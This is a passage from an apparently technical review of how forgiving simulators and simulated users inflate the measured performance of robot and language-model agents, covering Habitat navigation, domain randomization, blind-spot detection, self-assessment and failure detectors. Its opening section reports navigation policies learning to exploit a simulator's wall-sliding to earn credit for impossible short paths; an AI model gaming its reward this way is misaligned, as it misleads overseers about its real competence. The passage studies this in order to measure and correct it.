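Kadian and colleagues traced much of the problem to collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall, whereas the real robot had bump sensors and stopped. Training favoured direct paths, and Habitat measured each step as a straight line from the robot's old position to its new one, even if that line cut through an obstacle. A policy could therefore steer the robot into a corner, let it slide around, and get credit for a shorter path than any real robot could take.

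The team then tried to make the simulator better predict real-world performance by testing it with sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The SRCC was highest with sliding off and no random error, reaching 0.844 for success rates and rising from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL. SPL scores a failed run as 0 and a successful run as the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled. With these settings, the number of model pairs that the simulator ranked in the wrong order by SPL fell from 9 to 5, out of 36.

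The nine models were the same as before, so the test had improved but the robots' driving had not. The 0.844 is probably slightly too high, because it comes from the best of 22 settings, all judged against the same real runs.

Six of the nine models had trained with sliding already off. Averaging the SPL scores that Kadian and colleagues report for the matched room gives:

| Training | Models | Simulator with sliding | Real robot | Simulator without sliding |
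|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on | 3 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Sliding off | 6 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Scores in the simulator with sliding exceeded real-world scores by 0.16 for the models that had trained with sliding and by 0.08 for the others, as one would expect if training had taught the first group to exploit collisions. But that group also did slightly better on the real robot. The comparison is rough because there were only nine models, and only the six trained without sliding also trained with random movement errors. Still, training in the forgiving simulator mainly made the scores less trustworthy, and there is no sign that it made the robots worse.

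### A default setting that stayed on

Habitat allows sliding unless researchers switch it off. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, checked the code of six navigation projects and found that five had switched sliding off. The sixth, FGPrompt, left it on, which they confirmed by running its code.

FGPrompt reported a 92% success rate at image-goal navigation, in which an agent must find the place where a photograph was taken. Its agent used a small network and learned by reinforcement learning alone, yet it came close to the 94% of DEBiT, a larger agent whose vision module had first learned to judge the relative position of two views. The result suggested that an agent could do without this extra training.

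Monaci and colleagues retrained both designs under the same conditions, with and without sliding. Their success rates were:

| Training | Test | FGPrompt's design | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding | With sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Without sliding | Without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| With sliding | Without sliding | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| With sliding, then further training without it | Without sliding | 65.7% | 79.6% |

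Without sliding, DEBiT's lead grows from 7 points to 50. The default setting, which allows sliding, had therefore both raised scores and supported a mistaken conclusion about which method works.

The fall from 83.6% to 31.7% reflects both a harder test and different training. Comparing the first and third rows isolates the effect of the test, because the policy is the same in both. By that measure, sliding inflated the score by 29 points for FGPrompt's design and 31 for DEBiT. In most of the failures, the agent got stuck against an obstacle far from the goal and ran out of time.

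The effect of training with sliding depended on the agent. On the test without sliding, DEBiT did 22 points worse if it had trained with sliding, but FGPrompt's design did 23 points better. Monaci and colleagues suggest that FGPrompt's small agent, when it trained without sliding, got stuck so often that it rarely reached a goal and so learned little about recognizing one. If they are right, an agent can become more competent by starting in a forgiving environment than by training under strict conditions from the outset. All of these tests were in simulation.

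This comes close to the experiment that would link forgiving training to inflated estimates. It lacks only the estimates, which the agents' value functions could have supplied. If the value functions of the agents trained with sliding had predicted much more reward than those agents then collected without it, that would have been direct evidence of inflated estimates. Monaci and colleagues report success rates and path lengths but not this comparison.

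### When a higher score predicts worse performance

The correlation between simulated and real scores (SRCC) can also be negative. In *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) tested five networks that turn camera images into features for a robot's policy. They trained policies to imitate real demonstrations of four tasks: pushing a cube, reaching a position, picking up a bottle and opening a drawer. Then they compared success on the real robots with scores on CortexBench, a standard benchmark of 17 simulated tasks. The simulated scores came from separate policies that used the same networks but were trained in simulation. The SRCC was −0.475 for CortexBench and 0.895 for simulations they built to match their own hardware.

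A negative correlation is worse than a uniform drop. Suppose a simulator gives three policies the scores below, and consider two ways in which reality might differ:

| Policy | Simulator | Reality after a uniform drop | Reality with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| **SRCC** | | 1 | −1 |

The average score is 30 points too high in both cases. After a uniform drop, a team that deploys policy A still has the best policy, and it could learn from a few real trials to subtract 30 points from every score. If the order is reversed, the team deploys the worst policy and would have done better to choose at random. The SRCC doesn't measure how far the scores are inflated, so it is a perfect 1 after the uniform drop even though every score is far too high.

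The matched simulations used the same robots, camera positions and number of demonstrations as the real-world tests. The team also tested the last version of each policy, whereas CortexBench uses the version with the highest test score, and this selection inflates the result. On the drawer task, all five networks scored 100% in the benchmark, which used a different robot arm. They opened the drawer 27% to 67% of the time on the real arm and 33% to 57% of the time in the matched simulation.

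Each data point behind the −0.475 correlation is one network on one task, so the negative sign may come from tasks like the drawer, which were easy in the benchmark and hard in reality. It doesn't mean that better networks made worse robots. The correlation between each network's average score on CortexBench and its average success on the real robots is about +0.59, though with only five networks that figure is very uncertain.

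In these comparisons, every policy was tested in the kind of setting where it had trained, simulated or real. When Silwal and colleagues moved the policies trained in simulation to the real arm, success rates for all five networks fell to zero, from between 80% and 97% at reaching a position and from between 70% and 87% at picking up the bottle. Although the simulation predicted real results well, it was a very poor place to train. In navigation, by contrast, the simulator's score was too low. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in 800 scanned scenes found its goal in 60% of simulated runs and in nine out of ten real ones.

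### Training in many simulators at once

Since no simulator is exact, developers often train a policy in many slightly different ones. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) reviews this technique, known as domain randomization. Usually the program draws new values at the start of each rollout for properties such as masses, friction, motor delays, sensor noise and lighting. The policy has to do well on average across these simulations, so it can't rely on one exact value of friction. Some methods keep the ranges fixed, some adjust them using data from the real robot, and some train an adversary that picks disturbances to make the policy fail. Too little variation makes no difference, and the policy may learn nothing if there is too much.

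Among the six Habitat models trained without sliding, those trained with the full level of random movement error scored 0.11 to 0.15 higher in SPL on the real robot than models with the same sensors trained with half that level. Yet the simulator that best predicted the real results had no random error, so the best settings for training a robot differed from the best settings for testing it.

Randomization also covers only what developers think to vary. If robots slide along walls in every simulated world, varying masses and lighting won't teach a policy to avoid walls.

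Developers also have to decide how many simulated worlds are enough. Muratore and colleagues, whose 2019 paper defined simulation optimization bias, the amount by which selection inflates a simulated score, used an estimate related to that bias to decide when to stop training. Their program works as follows:

1. It trains a candidate policy in a sample of simulated worlds.
2. It makes several copies of the candidate and trains each one further in its own fresh sample of worlds.
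3. It compares each copy with the candidate in the worlds where that copy trained. If the copies do much better there, the candidate has probably adapted to peculiarities of its own sample.
4. It repeats the process with larger samples until an upper confidence bound on the copies' average advantage falls below a chosen limit.

The copies stand in for the best possible policy in each sample. For a candidate with parameters $\theta^c$, the expected advantage of that best policy is

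$$\mathbb{E}[\hat G_n(\theta^c)]=G(\theta^c)+b$$

where $G(\theta^c)$ is how far the candidate falls short of the policy that is really best, and $b$ is the simulation optimization bias. Neither can be negative, so if the sum is small, both are small. The program can underestimate the sum, because the copies may not find the best policy for their worlds. The guarantee also covers only worlds like those in the samples, and nothing in the procedure checks that the real robot is one of them.

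The team tried the method on two machines, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that moves to keep a pole upright. Policies trained in a single, unvaried simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but 2 of the trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained under the stopping rule mostly succeeded across 40 trials with the ball and 10 with the pole, but so did policies trained with another randomization method that lacked the rule. The trials are therefore good evidence for randomization but provide little evidence about whether the stopping rule adds anything.

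### Choosing a simulator and correcting its scores

Scores from some recent simulators correlate closely with real-robot results. At the end of 2025, *PolaRiS* still found poor correlations for leading general-purpose robot policies, but briefly training the policies on simulated demonstrations raised the correlations considerably. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with real results for picking up objects, and positive but less certain correlations for opening and closing things. *RoboWorld* (2026), which replaces the physics simulator with a neural network, reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-robot leaderboard across eight policies.

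Even with correlations this high, the real scores could all be lower than the simulated ones by a similar amount, so the size of the errors matters as well. In *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026), which covers 22 robot-task pairs, the simulated scores ranged from 0.11 below the real ones to 0.08 above. The simulated scores were therefore not consistently too high, at least on those tasks.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that Pearson correlation also becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. *SimFoundry* (2026) supplements it with mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest difference in real score between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies. In the example with three policies, it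 is 0 after the uniform drop and about 17 points with the order reversed.

Developers who want a simulator for training may need to judge it by how well the resulting policies perform in the real world. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* that a simulator can predict the world accurately and still produce worse policies than a less accurate one, because general accuracy doesn't ensure accuracy about the things that matter for decisions. Their method trains a policy in simulation, runs it in the real world, and uses the outcome to adjust the simulator in the direction that should improve real performance. They have tried it only on simple simulated examples. The method could in principle settle on a forgiving simulator if that were the best place to learn, as a simulator with sliding was for FGPrompt's design. The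 policy's score in that simulator would then be a bad guide to its real performance.

When the simulator is imperfect, a few real trials can correct its score. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) sets out the aim as a valid confidence interval for real performance, obtained from a small number of real trials and many simulated ones. One approach, which Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, include in their review of such methods, is prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it takes the average of $N$ simulated rollouts and adds the average difference between reality and simulation in $n$ trials that the team ran in both:

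$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-s_i)$$

Here $s$ and $r$ are the outcomes of single rollouts, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of many thousands of simulated rollouts. In 20 paired trials, it succeeds 18 times in the simulator, and 16 of those 18 also succeed in reality. The other two trials fail in both. The correction is −10 points, so the estimate is 80%. The 20 real trials alone would also give 80%, but with a standard error of 8.9 points instead of 6.7.

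A more lenient simulator adds almost no precision. If only 11 of the 18 simulated successes were also successes in reality, the estimate would be 55%, with a standard error of 10.7 points, compared with 11.1 for the real trials alone. The correction would still remove the inflation, but the team would need almost as many real trials as it would without the simulator.

Mahboob and colleagues propose a method that uses simulators to set the weight of each real trial, but never puts the simulators' scores into the average. Before each real trial, a set of simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the running estimate. The trial gets more weight the further the prediction is from that estimate and the more certain it is. Simulators that predict well gain influence over later weights.

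They tested this on a real robot arm that had to move a bucket 102 millimetres, and treated the average placement error over 119 trials as the true value. The "simulators" in this test were collections of simple probability distributions and did not model physics. With 30 real trials, most of the collections gave more accurate estimates than a plain average did, but a deliberately biased one did not help. The 90 sets of 30 trials behind these results all came from the same 119 trials and overlapped heavily, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

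## Whether reinforcement learning agents recognize situations they were not trained for

An agent that recognized an unfamiliar situation could lower its estimate of success, ask for help or stop. But some unfamiliar situations look exactly like familiar ones to the agent. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving agent whose simulator contained no ambulances or fire engines. Near an ambulance on a real road, it would confidently keep driving when it should pull over. Its representation of the road has no feature for emergency vehicles, so the agent treats a road with an ambulance and the same road without one as the same state. However long it trains in the simulator, it has to choose the same action in both cases, and a value function would predict the same reward for both.

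The ambulance is a hypothetical example, and the team did not measure any agent's confidence. They tested a way to use limited human help to find such states, which they call blind spots.

### Finding blind spots with feedback

A simulator state is a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look like that state. To find these states, the agent needs feedback from an "oracle", a person or system that sees the whole situation. The oracle can either correct the agent as it works in the real environment or demonstrate the task while the agent records where it would have acted differently. Either way, each observation labels a state as acceptable or unacceptable.

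The labels are noisy. An "acceptable" label is weak evidence that a state is safe, because the dangerous version of the state may not have come up yet. If an ambulance is present one time in ten, the probability that none of 20 independent observations includes one is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. An "unacceptable" label is conclusive if it comes from a correction, but one from a demonstration may be a false alarm, since two different actions can both be fine. A majority vote would be a poor way to combine these labels, because it would treat a state with 18 acceptable labels and 2 unacceptable ones as safe.

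Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a standard method for combining unreliable labels. It first guesses whether each state is safe by averaging that state's labels. It then estimates how often safe states and blind spots produce each kind of label, uses these rates to revise the guesses, and repeats both steps until the guesses stop changing. When the labels came from corrections, the team could fix one rate in advance because a safe state never produces an "unacceptable" label.

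The team then trained a classifier on the cleaned labels to predict which other states were blind spots. Because blind spots are rare, a classifier could be right most of the time by labeling every state safe. To prevent this, the team repeated the blind-spot examples in the training data, then set the cut-off so that the classifier flagged about the right proportion of states. The method works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. For example, an agent with no feature for ambulances might still register that a vehicle is unusually large.

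They tried it in two simple games, with a second trained agent, the oracle, standing in for the human. In one game, based on *Flappy Bird*, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes and learns to fly high. In the version that represents the real world, some pipes are copper, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high near them, but it can't see what a pipe is made of. Whenever the classifier flagged a state, the agent asked the oracle what to do. A strict oracle accepted only the best action, while a lenient one objected only to worse mistakes.

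| Source of feedback | Score, strict oracle | Steps on which it asked | Score, lenient oracle | Steps on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (never asks) | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, with the oracle reviewing each difference | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
| None (always asks) | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |

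With corrections, the agent made up slightly more than half of the difference between never asking and always asking. The result of −373 is worse than never asking, even though the review had removed the false alarms. The demonstrator flew low from the start, where the agent's different choices were still harmless, so the lenient oracle approved them. The classifier had no data on what happens when the bird is flying high beside a copper pipe, because a good demonstrator avoids the situations in which the agent most needs correction.

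Feedback coverage also mattered in the other game, where a paddle has to catch good fruit and avoid bad fruit that looks the same. The classifier's F1 score, which penalizes both missed blind spots and false alarms, was 0.99 on new states when a strict oracle labelled randomly chosen states, but 0.46 with corrections. However, a person wouldn't normally give feedback on random states.

### Disagreement among copies of an agent

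An agent can also fail even when the rules of its environment stay the same, because it learned from too few examples. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) mathematically split the gap between the quality of an agent's decisions in training and in deployment into two parts, one due to changes in the environment and the other due to how well the agent generalizes from its training.

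*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested agents on levels that had the same rules and dangers as the training levels and differed only in layout. The training levels were forgiving only in that an agent could master that particular set. Agents that performed perfectly on them still failed dangerously on new ones.

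The simpler levels were 5-by-5 grids with one lava square and one goal. In the harder version, the agent saw only the squares around it and uncovered the map as it moved. After training on 1,000 grids, DQN, the Q-learning agent with a deep neural network, still walked into lava on new grids. It could have failed harmlessly by wandering until its 50 steps ran out.

Kenton and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, an ensemble, they trained nine networks independently from different random starting points and averaged their value estimates. In one example, a single network's estimates would have led the agent into the lava, but the averaged estimates led it to a safe move. The second remedy was a classifier that blocked any move it predicted was likely to end in lava. The agent then tried its next-best move, and the attempt ended if every move was blocked. Both remedies significantly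 reduced catastrophes, including after training on very few grids. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the classifier solved fewer new grids than plain DQN, possibly because the classifier also blocked safe moves.

In CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin, ensembles did not significantly reduce falls into lava, with at most a slight improvement when there were 10 training levels. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents for each number of training levels (10, 25, 50 and 200) and combined each set of five by majority vote or by averaging their policies. They suspect the results differ from those in the grids because of timing. In a grid, the agent enters the lava immediately after the fatal move, whereas in CoinRun it jumps and lands in lava several steps later, and can't change course in mid-air.

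They then asked whether the five value functions could at least predict a fall. The agent got 5 points for reaching the coin and −5 for hitting lava or running out of time. Ignoring discounting, a value of $V$ therefore implies a success probability of $(V+5)/10$. The warning signal combined the mean $\mu$ of the five values with their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$U=\alpha\mu+\beta\sigma$$

Suppose all five values are 3. Each implies an 80% chance of success, and $\sigma$ is 0. If four values are 4 and the fifth is −1, the mean is still 3 but $\sigma$ is 2, which suggests the situation is unfamiliar.

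On 1,000 new levels, adding $\sigma$ improved predictions of a fall on the next step for agents that had trained on 10 levels. It helped less for predicting falls within the next ten steps, and less for agents that had trained on 25 levels. If the agent can't change course in mid-air, a warning one step before the lava will usually come too late to prevent the fall.

This is evidence that the ensemble's estimates could help predict failures. It doesn't show that the estimates were too high, because Kenton and colleagues did not compare predicted reward with actual reward. Disagreement among the copies also can't reveal an error they all share. For example, if five driving agents were trained without ambulances, nothing would cause their estimates to differ when an ambulance appeared, because none of them would have a feature for it.

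### Confidence from the agent's own simulations

An agent that plans with a model of the world can estimate its chances before it acts. Israelsen and colleagues set out a framework for this, factorized machine self-confidence, which divides the assessment into five factors:

- **Alignment quality:** whether the agent has correctly turned the user's wishes into a goal.
- **Model quality:** whether its model of the world matches the world.
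- **Solver quality:** whether its plan is good, given the model.
- **Outcome assessment:** whether the plan is likely to produce acceptable results.
- **Past experience:** how similar tasks have gone before.

They worked out detailed calculations for solver quality and outcome assessment. Their running example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. To assess outcomes, the agent simulates the delivery many times in its own model and notes the total reward $z$ each time. An evaluator sets the lowest acceptable reward, $z^*$. The agent then calculates its average gain above that standard, its average shortfall below it, and a score between −1 and 1:

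$$G=\mathbb{E}[\max(z-z^*,0)],\qquad L=\mathbb{E}[\max(z^*-z,0)],\qquad I_O=\frac{G-L}{G+L}$$

Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 10, capture carries a penalty of 20, and $z^*=0$. If the truck gets through in 80 of 100 simulations, $G$ is $0.8\times10=8$ and $L$ is $0.2\times20=4$, so the score is $4/12$, or 0.33. The score differs from the probability of success because it also depends on the sizes of the reward and penalty. If the penalty for capture were only 1, the score would be 0.95 with the same 80% success rate.

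Solver quality compares the rewards from the agent's plan with those from a more thorough planner. On a map with 13 intersections, planners that searched 6 steps ahead did about as well as one that searched 9. On a map with 45 intersections, planners that searched 7 or 10 steps ahead did much worse than one that searched 25, and so scored low on solver quality. Solver quality can therefore show that a planner suited to one environment is inadequate for another, provided the agent has a correct map of both.

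These scores also helped people decide when to use the truck. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarizes a trial in which 255 online workers each decided whether to send the truck on 40 simulated deliveries. Workers who saw one or both scores earned considerably more points than those who saw neither, reported somewhat more trust in the truck, and took about as long to decide.

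However, the agent calculates these scores inside its own model, so they will be too high if the model makes the task easier than it is. Suppose the real gang is faster than the simulated one and the truck gets through only 40 times in 100. The correct score is now $(4-12)/(4+12)=-0.5$, but the agent still calculates 0.33. Running more simulations would make the 0.33 more precise without bringing it closer to −0.5. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the data come largely from the agent's "own rendition of the task" and may be untrustworthy. The trial with online workers could not expose this problem, because work on the two scores had assumed that the model described the task perfectly. The trial is good evidence that accurate self-assessments help people, but not that self-assessments stay accurate in a new environment.

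### Checking the model against the world

The model-quality factor is supposed to catch this error by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. If the match is poor, the user should distrust the outcome assessment too. Israelsen and colleagues only sketch how to calculate the factor. One option is a statistical test of whether the model could plausibly have produced the agent's logs, but the truck has no logs from a new road network before its first delivery there.

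The check can also run during the task. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, used a measure called the surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed:

$$\mathrm{SI}(e)=\sum_{e':\,p(e')<p(e)}p(e')$$

For example, a model might predict a 60% chance that the agent will see no craters, a 25% chance of one, 11% of two and 4% of three. If the agent sees one crater, the index is $11\%+4\%=15\%$. If it sees two, the index is 4%, which is below the 5% limit that Conlon and colleagues used, so the agent updates its map and simulates the rest of the task again.

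One test came close to the conditions in which forgiving training should cause problems. A simulated vehicle had to reach one of three goals on a 50-by-50 grid. It learned its policies by Q-learning with no obstacles present, then had to make deliveries among craters that damaged it and dust that disturbed its movements. At the tenth step, the obstacles moved without warning. Over 100 attempts per method, agents that reassessed their chances after a surprise made significantly more deliveries than agents that assessed them only at the start or chose a goal at random. When the obstacles did not move, reassessment made no difference. In a second test, the agent's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared.

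So the check has passed a test under a change of environment, but the test was easy. The agent's map of obstacles was out of date, but its model of how the vehicle moves was an exact copy of the simulator's, so its next simulation was accurate once it had seen the new obstacles. If the model had underestimated the damage from craters, a surprise might have triggered a reassessment, but the new estimate would have contained the same mistake. The agent's obstacle-free training also had no obvious way to inflate the estimate, which came from the accurate model instead. Conlon and colleagues did not report how closely stated confidence matched the success rate.

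A later study, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), used a physical robot, and according to Israelsen and colleagues, self-assessments helped its human supervisors too. A robot can also ask people instead of relying on its own model. When the system in *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) doesn't recognize its surroundings, it asks a human how competent it is there and stores the answer for similar places.

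### Predicting failure in general-purpose robots

The policies in these studies were small and mostly learned a single task. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector for these models, they succeed at 80–90% of tasks like those in their training but only 30–60% of new ones. Because they often succeed at new tasks, a detector can't treat everything unfamiliar as a failure.

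SAFE uses a small network to compute a failure score from the activity in the model's final layer during an attempt. The network learns from successful and failed attempts at several tasks and is then tested on others. Its AUROC, averaged over four combinations of model and simulator, was 0.81 on the tasks it was trained on and 0.78 on new ones. Two methods that look for unusual inputs dropped more, one from 0.75 to 0.66 and the other from 0.80 to 0.71. Measures based on the model's output probabilities, which applied to only two of the combinations, scored between 0.54 and 0.62 on new tasks, little better than chance.

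SAFE had the best average, but other methods beat it on new tasks in two of the four combinations. The top scorer in each of those two samples several actions at every step, which is slow for a large model, but some methods that need only one action also scored slightly higher than SAFE. AUROC measures only discrimination, so these results don't show whether the robots would overestimate their chances of success.

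SAFE uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past results, to decide when to raise an alarm. This guarantees that false alarms will interrupt no more than a chosen fraction of successful attempts, but only if new attempts resemble those used to set the threshold, which came from familiar tasks. The guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. A later detector, *ReAP* (2026), predicts the risk of failure from both the robot's actions and what its camera shows.

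SAFE needs examples of failure, and a forgiving environment supplies few of them. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), needs only successful attempts and a description of the task. One part checks whether the robot's planned movements stay consistent from moment to moment. The other uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, to judge whether the robot is making progress. In SAFE's comparison, the consistency check alone had an AUROC of 0.85 on new tasks with one robot model and 0.48, no better than chance, with another. The consistency check can miss a robot whose plans are consistent but wrong. For example, a robot that learned in a simulator to slide along walls might drive into a real wall while its plans stay consistent, and only the progress check would have a chance of detecting that it was stuck.

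## How simulated users and reliable tools make tasks easier for language-model agents

Language-model agents usually train with simulated customers and tools, which tend to behave better than real ones. Most researchers who have studied the effect compared success rates without asking the agents how well they expected to do, so their findings concern inflated scores. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did measure agents' estimates of their own performance in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, which covered agents that searched for information or ran code.

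### Why builders keep customers clear and tools reliable

In τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer. It follows instructions that the agent doesn't see, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent talks to the customer, follows a written company policy, and uses tools that read and change a database. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state and awards 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.

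Training requires far more of these environments than people could staff or write by hand. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes running up to 32,000 at once. For each one, software starts from a description of a business, writes more than 60 tools and the databases behind them, and tests the code. It then picks a chain of tools, fills the databases with the records the chain needs, and writes a customer request that the chain can fulfil, so every request the agent sees has a solution.

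The tools have to be reliable because the reward depends on them. If the software added tools at random, their databases might contradict one another. A correct series of tool calls could then fail, and training would penalize the agent for it. The LongCat software avoids this by adding a tool only when everything it depends on is already in place. According to *Learning to Act under Noise*, builders also restrict simulated customers to being clear and helpful.

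Before reinforcement learning, the LongCat team trained its model to imitate example conversations. For tool use, the team kept only conversations that ended correctly and excluded failed tool calls from what the model learned. Developers also commonly drop tasks that a model almost always or almost never solves. An agent's success rate in training therefore depends partly on the developers' choices and need not resemble its success rate in actual use.

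### How real customers differ

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 people and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers in the same 165 tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time when people played the customer. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, and its success rate reached 77.8% with some of them. It did worse than with people when the customer was played by any of four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues think these four models were bad at following the role-play instructions.

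In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant playing the customer typed only those, and later couldn't say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it had no order number, and finished in three turns. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o used polite words about three times as often as people did.

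Zhou and colleagues combined such comparisons in a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

$$\mathrm{USI}=\tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-E)+R\big)$$

The four $D$ scores compare simulated and real customers' style, how they give information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to errors. $R$ measures how closely simulated and real customers agree in their ratings of the agent. $E$ is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers across five levels of task difficulty. $E$ is called an expected calibration error, but its calculation doesn't use any agent's confidence. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another averaged 92.7.

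A simulated customer can do poorly on one part of the index and well on another. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for style, but its $E$ was 0.096, not much above the 0.081 for people compared with other people, so it can't have raised the agent's overall success rate by more than about 10 points. An unnaturally polite customer therefore doesn't always inflate the agent's score by much, and the study doesn't establish which habits of simulated customers make the tasks easier. When the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, GPT-5-mini's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks, and its $E$ rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

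Simulated customers also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall ratings were 18% higher. But it was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

The automatic reward had little relation to participants' own judgments. They reported success in 71% of the conversations that got no reward and 67% of those that did. Correct refusals explain some of this, since the agent got the reward in 81% of the conversations where participants reported that company policy had ruled out their request. But customers can't see the database, so they may also be satisfied when the agent has recorded the wrong thing. Neither measure is clearly right, and τ-bench's tasks and rewards have known faults.

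A simulator could match the human success rate and still make the agent fail for different reasons. Kantharuban and Mueller tested for this in *CUEing User Simulators* in October 2026. Their system turns a record of a real customer's conversation into a list of numbers, then turns that list into written instructions that any language model can follow to play the customer. The researchers replayed 483 of the conversations people had with GPT-5.2 and compared the outcomes.

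The benefit of fitting the simulator to real users depended on which model played the customer. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, fitting cut the error in the success rate from 21 points to 12. With GPT 5.4 Mini the error stayed at 9 points, and with the small model Llama 3.1 8B it grew from 21 to 35. For tasks on which the agent was at fault with both the real and the simulated customer, Kantharuban and Mueller also scored how well the kinds of failure matched, from 0 to 1. Fitting raised this score from 0.14 to 0.22 with Gemini and from 0.16 to 0.24 with GPT, so the same failures still recurred only some of the time.

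Simulated users that sounded human didn't necessarily produce realistic outcomes either. With Gemini, a rival method, PPol, scored highest on one measure of natural behaviour, but its success rate was 34 points off, further off than the benchmark's ordinary simulator. Kantharuban and Mueller recommend checking outcomes directly.

### Adding faults to the tests

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made existing tests harder in *AgentNoiseBench*, rather than making simulated customers more human. They drew up a list of common problems from logs of real conversations. Their difficult customers give vague or contradictory instructions, add irrelevant details, change the subject, or probe the limits of what the agent knows. Their faulty tools fail or return results that are incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded with irrelevant material.

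A language model $\mathcal G$ introduces these problems by rewriting a customer's message or a tool's result, $x$, according to a prompt $\theta$. The team searched for the prompt that most reduced the performance of a strong reference agent while leaving the task solvable:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{deg}}\big(A_{\text{ref}},\mathcal G(x;\theta)\big)\quad\text{subject to the task remaining solvable}$$

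The researchers used the same prompt for every agent they tested. They chose it to do as much damage as possible, so developers can't use the results to estimate how much damage ordinary faults would do.

Here are the success rates, in percent, for six models on τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench) and VitaBench (which covers food delivery, shops and travel). All except GPT-4.1 used extended reasoning. The last row averages all 25 reported model settings.

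| Model | τ², no faults | τ², faulty tools | τ², difficult customers | Vita, no faults | Vita, faulty tools | Vita, difficult customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 87 | 56 | 78 | 47 | 34 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 61 | 72 | 53 | 45 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 57 | 65 | 51 | 41 | 41 |
| o3 | 70 | 57 | 68 | 50 | 46 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 31 | 50 | 29 | 14 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 30 | 50 | 41 | 31 | 33 |
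| **Average of all 25** | 64 | 42 | 56 | 41 | 32 | 33 |

On average, the problems lowered agents' scores by 20.8% relative to their fault-free scores. They also changed which model scored best. Qwen3-Max led GPT-5.2 by 6 points on the ordinary τ²-bench but trailed it by 5 when tools were faulty. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to faulty tools than to difficult customers. That is clearly true on τ²-bench, but on VitaBench the averages are almost equal.

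The team also tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next words. In ordinary conversations, entropy fell as the agent worked towards a solution. With difficult customers it started high, and with faulty tools it stayed high from the middle of the task onwards. The models' outputs thus reflected these difficulties in some way, but entropy isn't an estimate of the chance of success, and the team didn't ask the agents to estimate that chance.

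### Training with faults

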